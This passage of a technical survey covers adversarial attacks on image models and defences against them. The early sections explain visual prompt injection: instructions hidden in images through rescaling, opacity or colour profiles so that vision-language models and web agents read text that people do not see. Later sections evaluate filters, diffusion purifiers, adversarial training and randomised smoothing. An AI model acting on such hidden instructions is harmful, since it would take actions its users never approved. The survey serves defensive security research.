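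Later attacks adapt to the target. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted the picture in response to the model's answers. Their attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with an average of 32.1% for pictures prepared without feedback. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test that counts an attack only if the model finds no instruction in the picture at its original size but finds one after rescaling. Otherwise, an experiment could count text that was small but already legible before rescaling.

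A newer model does not remove the gap, because the resizer runs before the model. If the model accepts larger images, the attack is harder at a given upload size, but the attacker can upload a larger file if the service allows it.

### Other disagreements over the same file

**Transparency.** A PNG file can give each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1. On a white page, a viewer shows a grey pixel of brightness c as

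αc + (1 − α) × 255

Some software for preparing images discards each pixel's opacity α and passes only its stored brightness c to the model. An attacker who wants a person to see brightness v on a white page and the model to receive m stores c = m and sets α = (255 − v)/(255 − m). For example, black at 20% opacity looks light grey to the person, but the model receives black. The formula works wherever v is at least as bright as m, so the attacker can fit the visible picture into the lighter half of the brightness range and the hidden one into the darker half. The attack fails on a dark page, and it is harder in colour because the three colour values share one opacity.

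An image file's **colour profile** specifies which colour each pixel value stands for. Browsers generally apply it, but software that loads images for a model may ignore it. The profile applies the same mapping to the whole picture, so it can't add an object, but it can map two different values to nearly the same shade. Text written in one value on a background of the other would then be invisible in the browser but clear in the raw pixel values.

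Decoders can also produce different pictures from the same file. An animated PNG may contain a still image that is not part of the animation. A browser plays the animation, while a program that doesn't support animated PNGs reads the still image. Decoders differ much less on an ordinary JPEG. They may round differently or use different methods to enlarge the colour information, which the file usually stores at reduced resolution. These differences are too small to change what the picture shows, but they can disturb a perturbation of only one or two brightness levels.

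Camera processors differ from one another more than file decoders do, and Phan and colleagues used this to target a single car camera's processor. Gradients can't be computed through a processor chip, so they used a differentiable approximation of its processing. They then optimised the perturbation so that the classifier would give a wrong label when the image came through the chosen processor and the right label when it came through the others. A manufacturer that tested the same classifier with a different camera would miss the attack.

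### When the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing

Resizing also hinders attackers who don't account for it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini ran several label-only attacks on a classifier with and without common preprocessing steps. One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, needed a change with an average L2 norm of 3.6 to fool the classifier alone. When the system first shrank images from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels, the average rose to 16.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing and 25.5 with bilinear resizing.

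The nearest-neighbour result follows from the number of pixels the resizer drops. It keeps about one pixel in 21, so only that share of a random pattern's squared change reaches the model. To compensate, the L2 norm has to grow by a factor of √20.9, or 4.57, from 3.6 to 16.5. More queries did not offset this increase.

An attacker who knows the resizing method can attack the resized image, then work out the smallest change to the original that produces the altered version. For nearest-neighbour resizing, this reduced the norm to 3.7, almost as low as for an attack on the classifier alone.

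To find out which method a system uses, Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one level in a single pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Almost any further alteration to these images is likely to change one of the labels. They then guess a method and alter both images in ways that method would completely erase. If the guess is right, the labels stay the same. Otherwise, part of the alteration remains and will probably change a label.

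On models hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, identifying the resizing method took an average of 632 queries when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, and 49 when the search covered only the usual settings. The attacker can then reuse the answer for every later image.

Knowing about JPEG compression helped attackers even more. Compression at quality 60 raised the required norm to 9.2 for an attacker who ignored it, but one who took it into account needed only 1.5, less than for the classifier alone. This is probably because JPEG rounds values, so a tiny change can push a value over a threshold and make it jump by a whole step. Compression by neural networks was harder to overcome. Against one such method, an attacker who took the compression into account still needed a norm of 15.8, compared with 25.1 for one who ignored it.

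Face recognition adds another complication because the software has to find and crop the face before comparing it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the perturbation can interfere with face detection and so weaken an attack even when the attacker knows the model. Varying the image while computing the perturbation improved transfer by up to 27%. Keeping the preprocessing secret therefore makes an attack harder, but for common settings it adds only a few dozen to a few hundred queries.

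### Making the person and the model see the same image

Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging where its blurring doesn't harm later steps. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a supposedly safe resizing method, since implementations vary and attacks are not limited to the common ones. The original attack depends on pixels that resizing leaves unread, and averaging reads them all. But averaging can't guarantee that an image shows the same thing at every size, because some images show one thing in their fine detail and another in their broad shapes, and shrinking keeps only the broad shapes. Ordinary adversarial perturbations can also survive averaging.

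Trail of Bits would rather limit the dimensions of uploads than shrink images. The model then receives the same image the user uploaded, but the system rejects large photographs, which users must then shrink themselves.

Disagreements between decoders need a different fix. A service can decode each upload once, place transparent areas on a fixed background, apply the colour profile and save the result as plain pixel values. If the display and the model both use that copy, hidden layers and unused still images no longer have any effect. The service also has to resize the image once and use the result for both, or the display may still show a larger picture than the model receives.

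If images must be shrunk, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. A preview would have exposed the red panel of text in its Gemini demonstration. It doesn't protect an agent that processes screenshots unattended, and a person looking at the preview would still miss faint noise. For agents, Trail of Bits considers explicit approval of sensitive actions the strongest defence, because it works even if the hidden text reaches the model. Approval doesn't help when a content filter mislabels a picture, because the filter takes no action that a user could be asked to approve.

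## Filtering and purifying images before the model sees them

Even if a service decodes and resizes every upload safely, the model still receives any faint noise an attacker has added. A preprocessing defence tries to remove that noise with one more step, such as blurring the image slightly, rounding its colours or redrawing it with a generative model. This step does not change the model, so an operator can put the same filter in front of any classifier, including one bought from another company.

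The main objection is short. If g is the filter and f the model, the system outputs

f(g(x))

which is itself a function from pixel values to labels, with its own loss and its own gradient. An attacker who knows g can attack the pair with the same methods as before, and nothing guarantees that the pair is harder to fool than f alone.

No filter can remove the effect of every small change to every image and still let the model tell different images apart. Suppose a filter gave the same output for any two images whose pixel values differ by at most 8 levels, so that no attack within that limit had any effect. One can fade a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat in 32 steps, each changing pixel values by at most 8 levels. The filter's output would stay the same at every step, so the model would receive the same image for the dog and the cat.

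There are exceptions, but none covers the ordinary case of a photograph and an attacker who knows the filter. Scanned text in pure black and white contains no greys, so a filter that turns every value below 128 black and every other value white removes a change of 8 levels without losing any of the original. Safe resizing works because it fixes a flaw in the resizer rather than the model. Voting over many noisy copies of an image can provide a mathematical guarantee, but only for small changes. An attacker who doesn't know the filter, and can't find out, has to guess.

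### Averaging filters on traffic signs

In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) tested how much an attack's success depends on where the attacker gains access. They considered access after the filter, in the memory from which the model reads its input; between the camera and the filter; and in front of the camera. They trained a small network on German traffic signs and used three standard attacks to make it misread them in five chosen ways, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit.

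The filter replaced each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Every attack worked when the altered image entered after the filter, but the network recognised the signs correctly when the image had to pass through it. Averaging works here because standard attacks produce changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next. If 32 neighbouring pixels each move up or down by 8 levels at random, their average typically moves by only 1.4.

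More smoothing raised the share of signs for which the right label was among the network's top five, until the filter averaged over about 32 neighbours. Beyond that, the share fell because the blur removed details of the signs themselves. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) reports a later test with four attacks, in which the same measure rose from 10% to 89% and then declined.

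The 2018 team then included the filter in the attack. After each adjustment to the image, they filtered it, measured how far the model's output was from the one they wanted, and adjusted the image again. The model went back to misreading the images, with slightly lower confidence. The test covered only five pairs of signs and one small network, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. But the result is what we would expect if the objection is right, since an attack that has to survive averaging will mostly consist of changes that push neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

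A filter has no effect if the attacker alters the image after it has been filtered, because the system then computes f(x′) on the altered image. A noise filter inside a camera, for example, can't remove changes made by a device on the camera's cable. A filter on the receiving computer is better placed, but an intruder who controls that computer can still alter the filtered image in memory. Upload services are in the best position because they filter every image after it is uploaded.

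### Rounding and compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Cutting 256 levels to 8 puts them about 36 apart, so one might expect a change of 8 to disappear. For most pixels it does. But if the photograph's values lie evenly between the levels, about 22% of them (8 divided by 36.4) are close enough to a rounding boundary for a change of 8 to take them across it, and each of those jumps by 36. The average shift is

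0.22 × 36.4 ≈ 8

which is exactly what it was without the filter.

In the linear example with 150,528 equal weights, the attacker shifted the score by 4.7. After rounding, the shift is still 4.7, give or take about 0.02. Rounding can even help an attacker who knows where the rounding boundaries are, because they can leave 78% of the values unchanged and move each of the others just far enough to cross a boundary. This shifts the score by as much as before, but the L2 norm of the change is less than a third as large.

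JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns from broad to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Lower quality settings use larger steps, particularly for fine patterns, where much adversarial noise lies. As with rounding pixel values, a small change to a pattern's strength usually disappears, but one that crosses a rounding boundary grows to a whole step.

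How well JPEG compression works as a defence depends on which quality settings the attacker prepared for. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked photographs containing text, with changes limited to 8 levels, and asked a vision-language model questions about them. In their first set of attacks, the strongest compression training covered qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy was 60.1% with JPEG at quality 30, 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10, so the filter looked better the further its quality was from the range used in training. When they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy with a version of the quality-20 filter fell from 70.6% to 58.5%.

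### Why weak filters looked strong

For several years, researchers reported filters that seemed to stop even attackers with full access to the model. The rounding example shows how this could happen. Rounding is a step function, with a slope of zero on every step. An attacker who computes the gradient of f(g(x)) in the ordinary way gets zero for every pixel, so projected gradient descent never changes the image. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the defence look perfect in the experiment even though images that fool the system still exist.

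*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies two other common causes. Some defences transform the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice is unreliable for the next. Others run the image through many successive neural-network computations, which make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

For filters without a usable slope, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A filter that cleans an image without spoiling it has to return something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x and its slope is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore use

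∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In practice, the attacker runs the image through the real filter, computes the model's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image as though the filter had a slope of 1. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps. More complicated filters need a different smooth approximation. The attacker still has to use the real filter in the forward direction. Against two defences, using the approximation in both directions made the attack many times weaker or completely useless.

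Random filters call for averaging. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where E is the average over all the random choices. The attacker draws perhaps ten or thirty of them, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), finds a change that works for most of the transformations instead of one.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the other two were versions of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on pixel changes given in each defence's paper.

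Several of the seven defences were image filters. Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed five: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The best kept ImageNet accuracy above 60%. BPDA and EOT cut it to 0% with a typical pixel change of about 13 levels out of 255, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label every time.

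Another defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack all the possible sizes and positions at once, and their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the system in all ten tries.

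Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks do better than repeated steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that gradients miss.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Many later papers treated the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that passing doesn't rule out gradient masking, because some defences that mask gradients show none of the listed signs. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, gives more convincing evidence.

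### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

Rounding and blurring process all images the same way, whether or not they resemble real photographs. A generative model has learned what photographs tend to look like, so it might be able to remove a perturbation and keep the picture. The most successful version of this defence uses diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators. These models are trained to remove random noise from images a little at a time, so they can turn pure noise into a new picture.

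Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, started from the suspect image instead. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. It reduces the contrast of the image slightly and adds random noise: xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. Here n is fresh noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t goes from 0 to 1.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise again, in about a hundred small steps.
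3. The classifier labels the result.

For the small images of CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9 and the added noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 levels on the 0–255 scale. That is five times the attacker's limit of 8, so the noise hides the perturbation but leaves the object recognisable. They proved that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images can only shrink as the noise increases. However, the difference between images of cats and dogs shrinks too, so more noise lowers accuracy on ordinary images and, beyond some level, on attacked ones as well.

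When Nie and colleagues first tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it scored higher than the best adversarially trained networks that used no extra data. With a limit of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 70.64% with DiffPure and 65.24% for the best such network. With a limit of 4 levels on ImageNet, the figures were 40.93% and 37.89%. DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images was 89.02% on CIFAR-10 and 67.79% on ImageNet. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of the same general design gets about 95%.

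The method was also slow. On a V100 graphics card, labelling one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds instead of 0.055, and an ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds instead of 0.062. Nie and colleagues accepted that this ruled out real-time use.

### Why the first scores were too high

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through a hundred passes of a large network, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately the software solves the equation.

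In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradients more directly. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps, and a chain that short fits in memory, so they computed gradients through the short version and tested the resulting images on the full one. Under projected gradient descent with averaging over 20 random purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the direct gradients. GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which cleans images without diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

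The GDMP and DISCO scores came from BPDA, the method that broke the filters of 2018. BPDA works much less well on diffusion purifiers, and left DiffPure at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG return nearly the image they receive, whereas a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even a clean one, so BPDA's slope of 1 is a bad approximation. It also found that purifiers seldom restore the original image, and mostly smooth the perturbation into something less harmful.

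AutoAttack also turned out to be a weak test. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy against it, nearly 17 percentage points more than against projected gradient descent with the same kind of averaging. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, so that the results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

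### Counting every attempt

DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same altered image may fool the system on one try and fail on the next. Early tests purified each finished attack image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the image. If each submission has a 10% chance of success, ten submissions have a 65% chance of at least one success.

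Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected both the gradients and the counting. They found errors, some very small, in every earlier implementation that computed full gradients. For instance, rounding in one widely used software library could make the backward calculation run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from the forward one. They also averaged over more random purifications. The table shows DiffPure's remaining accuracy in successive tests. All but the last row use a limit of 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

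| Test | The attack succeeds if the model mislabels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | a single purified copy | 70.64% | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | a single purified copy | 46.84% | 38.71% |
| Kassis and colleagues | any of 10 copies (8 for ImageNet) | 17.19% | 12.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | most of those copies | 39.45% | 29.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes | most copies | 3.13% | 0% |

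Kassis and colleagues used larger classifiers than those in the first two rows, but this accounts for only a few points. On the larger CIFAR-10 classifier, Lee and Kim's attack had left 51.13%.

The relevant row depends on the system. The third row applies to a face check that allows someone ten attempts. A camera at a crossing is closer to the fourth row, because one bad frame in ten won't necessarily change the decision. Voting also helps on unaltered images, but the defender has to purify every image many times.

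The attack in the last row limits the overall difference between the original and altered images, as measured by a network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, rather than the change to each pixel. It makes smooth changes across whole neighbourhoods of pixels. Random noise hides sharp pixel-by-pixel changes but does much less to broad ones. The filter-aware attack on traffic signs had to get past averaging in much the same way.

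Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification fails in principle. DiffPure relies on the diffusion model always returning a natural image. But the diffusion model is also a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and the classifier together, and use them to steer each denoising step towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. Nie and colleagues had attacked the diffusion model alone, making its output differ as much as possible from its input, and accuracy was 85.04%. The same attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 75.91%, even with the weaker gradients.

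MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, shows how gradient masking can return in another form. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the suspect image only as a guide. Computing how the guide affects the result takes second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The attacks in the original tests therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, they measured 25.78% by majority vote, and 2.73% if one misclassified copy out of 128 purified copies counted as a failure.

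Lee and Kim found that putting a purifier in front of a model that already resists attacks made it less robust, although Nie and colleagues had reported a gain. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 69.03% accurate under attack on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier and 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noise steps. This is probably because the attacker can exploit the purifier as a second network, and the classifier receives slightly redrawn images that it never trained on.

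*NADD* (2026) argues that existing purifiers add too little noise because they are designed to preserve ordinary images, which leaves them weak against strong attacks. In Lee and Kim's tests, adding noise improved accuracy under attack up to about 200 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps, then reduced it. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares diffusion purifiers with neural compressors that produce realistic pictures, since both move an altered image back towards natural ones. It cautions that a hard-to-compute gradient does not prove that a defence is robust.

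### Purifiers in front of an AI agent

Most of these experiments used small images and a fixed list of labels. Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on an AI agent that reads whole web pages. The agent, which runs on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 levels, a plainly visible change designed to survive compression and rescaling. The strongest attack made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

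When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, a diffusion purifier kept the agent correct on 85.0% of attacked pages and lowered its accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. Low-compute filters that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, including rounding pixel values to 8 levels, kept the agent correct on at most 40.0% of attacked pages. JPEG compression at quality 10 kept it correct on 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

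Small print caused more difficulty because many diffusion models work at 256 × 256 pixels. Shrinking photographs of text to that size made the words unreadable and lowered accuracy by 35.7 points before any attack. Lin and colleagues avoided this by purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full size. Accuracy then fell by about 10.8 points on average with a single purified copy and by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 copies.

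Purifiers have become much faster. The version Lin and colleagues preferred runs the diffusion model four times instead of 200, which cut the time per copy of a text photograph from 63.70 seconds to 1.41 with almost no difference in accuracy. The vote over 20 copies still takes about 28 seconds of computing per image. With some purifiers, though, using fewer steps lowers accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) reports that accuracy under attack fell from 45.83% at 100 steps to 31.25% at five with the original random sampling method. With a sampling method that adds no new noise along the way, one step gave about the same accuracy as 100 (around 41%).

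The 85% figure applies to an attacker who has not prepared for the purifier, and DiffPure's history gives little reason to expect the same result against one who has. Filters that need little computation have been tested against both kinds of attacker. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of an attack on the Qwen3-VL model from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%.

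### When a filter is still worth having

Filters work best against attackers who did not account for the filter when computing their images. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an ImageNet classifier alone, its accuracy fell to zero. With DiffPure in front, accuracy on the same altered images was 67.01%, almost the 67.79% it got on clean images. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also found that purifiers restored much of a classifier's accuracy against attacks computed without the purifier. Many real attackers may not account for a filter, for example if they download a public model and send whatever images fool it to a commercial service.

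Secrecy is a weak basis for the defence, however. An attacker can use queries to identify a common filter, just as they can identify a resizing method. An attacker who can't send queries can still prepare for many filters at once, as Lin and colleagues did with their compression-proof attacks. Changing filters from time to time might work better against a device on a camera cable, because the attacker wouldn't know that the stored pattern had stopped working, but a pattern built to survive a range of filters might still work.

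A purifier's speed limits where it can be used. An insurer can take half a minute to process a retinal photograph, but a car that receives 30 frames a second can't wait even one second for each. JPEG compression or light smoothing is fast enough for the car and at mild settings reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is easier to attack.

Purifiers also don't stop attacks that leave no noise to remove, such as replacing a frame or erasing a pedestrian from a street scene. Text written into a screenshot is a particular problem for agents. Lin and colleagues worked to keep small print readable through purification, but a purifier that does this will also preserve the attacker's instructions.

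## Making predictions stable under small changes: adversarial training and randomised smoothing

A filter tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. A defender can also leave the perturbation in place and try to keep it from changing the label. No classifier can keep the label stable around every possible image, because the label has to change somewhere between a dog and a cat, but it could change too far from any real photograph for a small perturbation to reach. Adversarial training moves the change farther from real photographs by training the network on attacked images, but doesn't prove that the label is now stable. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and picks the most common label. It can prove that the label is stable, but only within a short distance of the image.

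### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on labelled photographs. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each photograph with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Neither has an exact solution for a large network, so engineers alternate between them:

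1. The software takes a batch of photographs and attacks each one with projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked images, keeping the correct labels.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss, then moves on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to run the attack again for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. Training on a stored set of altered images would only make the network resist attacks on its earlier weights.

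Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, and estimated that each training step therefore took nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that, for a ResNet-50 with 20 attack steps, one pass through the training images took 123.85 seconds, compared with 19.25 seconds for ordinary training. At that rate, a hundred passes would take almost three and a half hours instead of 32 minutes. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, so adversarial training is practical for a car's camera, where a diffusion purifier would be too slow.

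The method also needs far more images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million images made by image generators. That network classified 74% of test images correctly under attack.

### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with the accuracy of ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes.

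| Images | Attacker's limit | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, since ordinary networks have about zero accuracy under these attacks. But AutoAttack still makes the best robust network mislabel about one in five of the ImageNet photographs it normally gets right, even when each pixel value can change by at most 4 levels. That limit is a quarter of the one used in the transfer attacks on commercial models. The measured accuracy is also an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

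Some of the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary ones comes from differences in design and training data, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, which makes a system less accurate even if no one ever attacks it. The average drop was 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100, though the second figure comes from only ten networks.

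Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and in July 2026 its newest entry dated from 2024. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, came close to the record on CIFAR-10 with much less computation. They added random noise to each image, smoothed it repeatedly with an edge-preserving filter, and trained the network adversarially with both steps in place. Lee and Kim had found that putting a purifier in front of a robust network that was already trained weakened it, but this network was trained on filtered images.

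Accuracy was 90.12% on clean images and 74.32% under AutoAttack, or 73.00% when the attack averaged over the random noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains some of the extra robustness against larger changes, because most of that robustness disappeared under an attack they designed for their filter. The filter still helped under that attack, but they tested this only on their smaller networks.

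Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how much adversarial training would improve with more computing. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time. From a small study, they estimated that people would also label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. On a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8 levels can blur the difference between a horse and another animal. For roughly one image in ten, the original label no longer fits, so a network that still gave that label to all of them would be wrong about what some of them now show.

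### Changes the training did not include

Adversarial training uses one kind of change, and much of the network's robustness is specific to that kind. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across different ways of measuring the size of a change, based on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks. The digit classifier that Gilmer and colleagues broke by altering only the background was also adversarially trained.

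*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) dropped the limit. The researchers took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks labelled differently, each with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures.

Each network's label matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks necessarily averaged about 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each answer. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

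The search needed only the networks' scores, not their gradients, so someone who uploads pictures and can see the scores could look for images that most people recognise but a robust network misclassifies, without altering an existing photograph.

### Voting over noisy copies

AutoAttack may fail on an image for which a harmful perturbation exists. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead, up to a stated distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work builds on. To label an image x, the system

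1. makes many copies of x and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ;
2. runs the classifier on every copy;
3. returns the label with the most votes, or no label if the lead is too small to be reliable.

With pixel values scaled to 0–1, σ is often 0.25 or 0.5, so the noise is plainly visible. An ordinary classifier does badly on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs.

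Suppose the classifier gives the label "nobody waiting" to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the noise is large compared with δ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. The classifier that loses the most votes is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even there the share for "nobody waiting" falls only to

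Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve lies below z. The label keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which is true for every perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof holds for any classifier, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

In practice p is unknown, because it refers to infinitely many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.99. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

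*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too much for security. It proposes networks whose scores can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input, so they can be certified without sampling. The objection seems weak for a case like this one, because with the same votes, cutting the risk to one in a million would shrink the radius by only about 1%. Computing time is a bigger problem. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 copies without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds, but the system then declined to answer for 12% of photographs.

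### How far the guarantee reaches

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has an L2 norm of about 12.2, roughly ten times the guaranteed radius. A perturbation with a norm of 1.16, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about three quarters of one brightness level. Within the same radius, an attacker could instead change about 1,370 values (less than 1% of the total) by 8 levels each, or change a single value from 0 to 255.

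More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the image. To reach a radius of 12.2 with p still at 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white. No classifier could label 99% of such noisy copies correctly.

A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so changing each by 8 levels gives a norm of 1.74. Randomised smoothing and adversarial training can therefore be compared directly. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network resists AutoAttack on 75.28% at the 8-level limit. A certificate means that no harmful change exists within the radius, apart from a small statistical risk of error, whereas resisting AutoAttack means that its set of attacks found none. The certificate also covers changes that concentrate the same norm in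 a few pixels.

### Denoising before the vote

Early smoothed classifiers were inaccurate because they had to recognise objects through heavy noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before the classifier labelled it. Diffusion models already remove random noise, so the researchers could combine a public one with a public classifier and train neither. They certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points more than the previous best and up from the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had certified.

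This method uses almost the same components as DiffPure, the purifier whose accuracy kept falling as attacks improved. But the proof here holds for any function, including the denoiser and classifier combined, so even an attacker with perfect gradients through both cannot change the majority label within the radius.

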